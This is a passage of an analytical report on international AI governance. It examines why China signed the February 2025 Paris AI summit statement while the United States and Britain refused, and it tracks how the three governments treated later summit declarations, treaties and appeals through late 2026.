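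The signatories accepted a text that said very little about safety, and China's own researchers had asked for more, so it would be wrong to describe the signatories as the governments in favour of safety. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Shivaram that the United States might be "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety and giving China a chance to lead. That is a reasonable concern about Vance's speech, but it applies less well to the refusal, because a government could sign the Paris statement without doing anything further on safety.

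Of the United States and Britain, only Britain might fit the description of the refusers as the countries that took safety seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", whereas Vance had dismissed safety concerns as hand-wringing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but he did not name them or give their reasons, so it is unclear whether the description fits them.

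France would have struggled to satisfy both countries with a single revision. Stronger passages on weapons and loss of control would have answered part of the British complaint, but they would have moved the text towards existential risks, which the Americans wanted left out, according to the Times. Cutting the references to the UN might have pleased Washington, but it would have left Britain with even less clarity about global governance.

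## Whether the split in Paris marked a lasting shift

Commentators quickly took the list of signatures on the two-page statement as a sign of something larger, but disagreed about what. The three governments have since had several more texts to sign or refuse, and their decisions provide a way to check those early interpretations.

### Four readings of the split

Chinese state media suggested that the United States had left a role for China to fill. Citing analysts, Cao wrote in China Daily that the American absence gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". One analyst, Yasir Habib Khan, the head of a research institute in Pakistan, told Cao that China's AI policies reflected the interests of developing countries and would help them keep control of their data.

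An analysis from Paris on the news site Worldcrunch focused on the division within the West. It described the refusal as part of a wider American retreat from multilateral diplomacy and as a "taste of what's to come" for Europe, which it predicted would clash with Washington over technology rules. It also reported that Vance left the official dinner just before Zhang Guoqing spoke.

Some people speculated that the split would bring Europe and China closer on AI. According to an attendee who wrote for Geopolitechs about Chinese impressions of the summit, most were sceptical because of the deep ideological and policy differences between China and the EU.

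The remaining possibility is that little had changed, because the statement was vague and signing it required nothing of China. This is more an inference from the wording than the view of any particular commentator. The campaigners who called the statement vague were not trying to explain China's behaviour.

### China's record before Paris

China had signed an earlier summit text, the Bletchley Declaration, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*.

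Seoul was the exception. The leaders' declaration, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) both name the United States and Britain but not China. The list of ministerial signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also omits China.

These lists do not show whether China objected to the texts, stayed away or was never asked to sign. The emphasis on AI safety institutes may have made the texts less attractive to China, but the ministers also promised to narrow digital divides and help developing countries build AI capabilities, both of which China supported.

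China had not given up on the summit series. Two weeks before the Seoul meeting, it had agreed with France to take part in the next summit, in Paris. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and Geopolitechs noted that two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by the time of the Paris summit.

China had signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, so its Paris signature was a return to its earlier practice. The American change was larger, because the United States had signed all three earlier texts and then refused the Paris statement within weeks of Trump's return to office. Britain's refusal also broke with its record, since it had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second.

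### What the three governments signed

| Text | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| China's global governance action plan, July 2025 | Issued it alone | Not a joint text | Not a joint text |
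| France–China statement, December 2025 | Yes | Not a party | Not a party |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Yes | No | Not a named founder |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No | No | Yes |

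The Paris split, in which China signed and the United States and Britain did not, has not clearly recurred in any later text open to all three. The closest case is the agreement on China's own organisation.

### China's larger role

China began to claim a larger role in AI governance five months after the Paris summit, when it released a global action plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The plan called for international consensus, open-source models and a role for international institutions. *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (Simon, 2025), an opinion article in China Daily, says Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to guide and regulate AI worldwide. The United States had published its own AI action plan days before the conference.

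Xi promoted the idea himself that autumn at the leaders' summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Trump had met Xi beforehand but skipped the summit, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025). This is a clear example of China taking up a role that the United States had left.

A year after Li's proposal, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The organisation is based in Shanghai and is independent, though the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan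 University (2026).

Founding an international organisation takes far more effort than signing a French statement, so this is good evidence of Chinese ambition. It also partly supports a fear that Geopolitechs reported among some Chinese experts after Paris, that China would feel compelled to build its own governance system if the West kept excluding it. By August 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings had published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which described a growing rift.

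The founding members, however, only partly overlap with the Paris signatories. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia signed both the Paris statement and the treaty. Russia, Pakistan and Laos, which the ministry named as founders, did not sign the Paris statement, and neither did Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, which The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* added. None of the founders that the ministry named belongs to the EU. China's idea also predates the American refusal, since Xi's 2023 initiative had called for discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

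China's leadership is less apparent on the control of the most advanced systems. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

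China had asked for a similar institution in 2023. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch, but none from China, the United States, the United Kingdom or France did. The appeal remained open to other leaders, so these four countries could still sign later.

### What the United States gave up

The United States has continued to oppose global AI rules. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, September 2026) contrasted Washington's opposition with the position of China, which was "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump restated his opposition in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

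The United States still takes part in some AI diplomacy and has negotiated directly with China. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

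Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year. Its clearest outcome on AI was a reported agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview the next day, so this is only the US account. The agreement also concerns military AI, which the Paris statement excludes.

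Evidence of a broader agreement is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but a financial news site is weak evidence for a commitment of that importance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a planned action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, which is too general to count as an AI outcome.

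Despite the friendlier tone, disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

China built its own organisation for willing partners, but it still raised questions of safety and military use with the United States. These talks suggest that China had not simply replaced the United States.

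### A divided West

The New Delhi summit is the best evidence that the Western split over the Paris statement was temporary. The United States and Britain both endorsed its final declaration in February 2026, as did China and France, according to an official release quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed it initially, and three more countries joined later.

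The declaration's seven themes include "democratising AI resources" and access for social empowerment. The Trump administration could evidently accept some language about inclusion, whatever it thought of the Paris wording.

Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, sees a consistent policy in the United States' decisions to sign in New Delhi but not in Paris. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, he writes that the United States rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints, and accepted the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary.

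The Paris statement was also voluntary, which weakens this explanation. The UN panel and dialogue that the statement supports could at most have been a first step towards the constraints Nawar describes. Timing may explain as much, because Trump's AI action plan was unfinished during the Paris summit but seven months old by the New Delhi summit.

Europe and the United States were also closer on regulation than their split over the statement suggested. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) noted that Macron had promised in Paris to "simplify" Europe's rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". European leaders were already moving towards Vance's position when he criticised their regulations.

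Cooperation continued in other forums. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including those of China, Britain and the EU, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the Trump administration's answer to the Shanghai organisation, although China had agreed to it.

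Western governments split again over an AI statement in Paris on 9 November 2026, but this time Britain signed. Macron hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a separate document from the 2025 Paris statement. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

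*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions, and that China did not sign either. Stanciuc counted only six countries and left out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list is more reliable because it comes from a signatory government.

Britain signed the Paris Call, whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to work on incident reporting and early warning. Britain had complained that the 2025 Paris statement left out these security questions, so its explanation for refusing to sign that statement now looks more credible.

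Britain also signed without Washington, which shows that it will sometimes sign a French-led AI text that the United States has refused. The two countries did not form a lasting bloc against Europe. The American position may still have influenced Britain in February 2025, when it was dealing with a new US administration and the text was less appealing.

### Europe and China

People who doubted that Europe and China would draw closer have been right so far. Macron made a state visit to China in December 2025, and the two governments issued a joint statement on global governance. They referred to their 2024 declaration on AI in the preamble, but none of the numbered points is about AI.

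France expressed appreciation for China's Global Governance Initiative, which is broader than China's 2023 AI initiative, and wanted to involve China in a coordinated response to global economic problems during France's G7 presidency. So the diplomatic relationship remained warm, but it did not lead to any new agreement on AI in that statement.

Eleven months later Macron launched the Paris Call without China's signature. France and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but so did the United States and more than 80 other countries, which makes it poor evidence of a special Franco-Chinese partnership.

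European governments could disagree with Washington about a summit statement without moving towards Beijing. They were working with the United States and Britain through the G7, which had a "trusted partner" framework for AI by June 2026. The Next Web (2026) contrasted that framework with China's work through the UN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

### Whether the vague text cost China nothing

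China's record fits fairly well with the idea that signing the Paris statement required little of it. China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, which imposed no specific duties. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments and only pointed to voluntary initiatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). China did not join the Seoul texts, the September 2026 appeal or the Paris Call, which all address testing, dangerous capabilities or incident reporting in more detail.

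Those three cases warrant some caution. None of the texts was a treaty, and the French group CeSIA criticized even the Paris Call for being too weak. As Stanciuc noted, the Call contains no shared limits on risk. It is also unclear whether China had a chance to negotiate any of the texts, and a government that had no part in drafting a text might decline to join it regardless of what it required.

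China appears to sign general statements readily when they suit its existing programme, and to put more effort into institutions that it leads. The effort involved cannot fully explain its choices, since China was willing to take on the work of hosting an international organisation when it could shape the terms.

The pattern has left the most specific proposals on frontier AI without the two leading AI powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) suggested that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control of AI, and argued that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.
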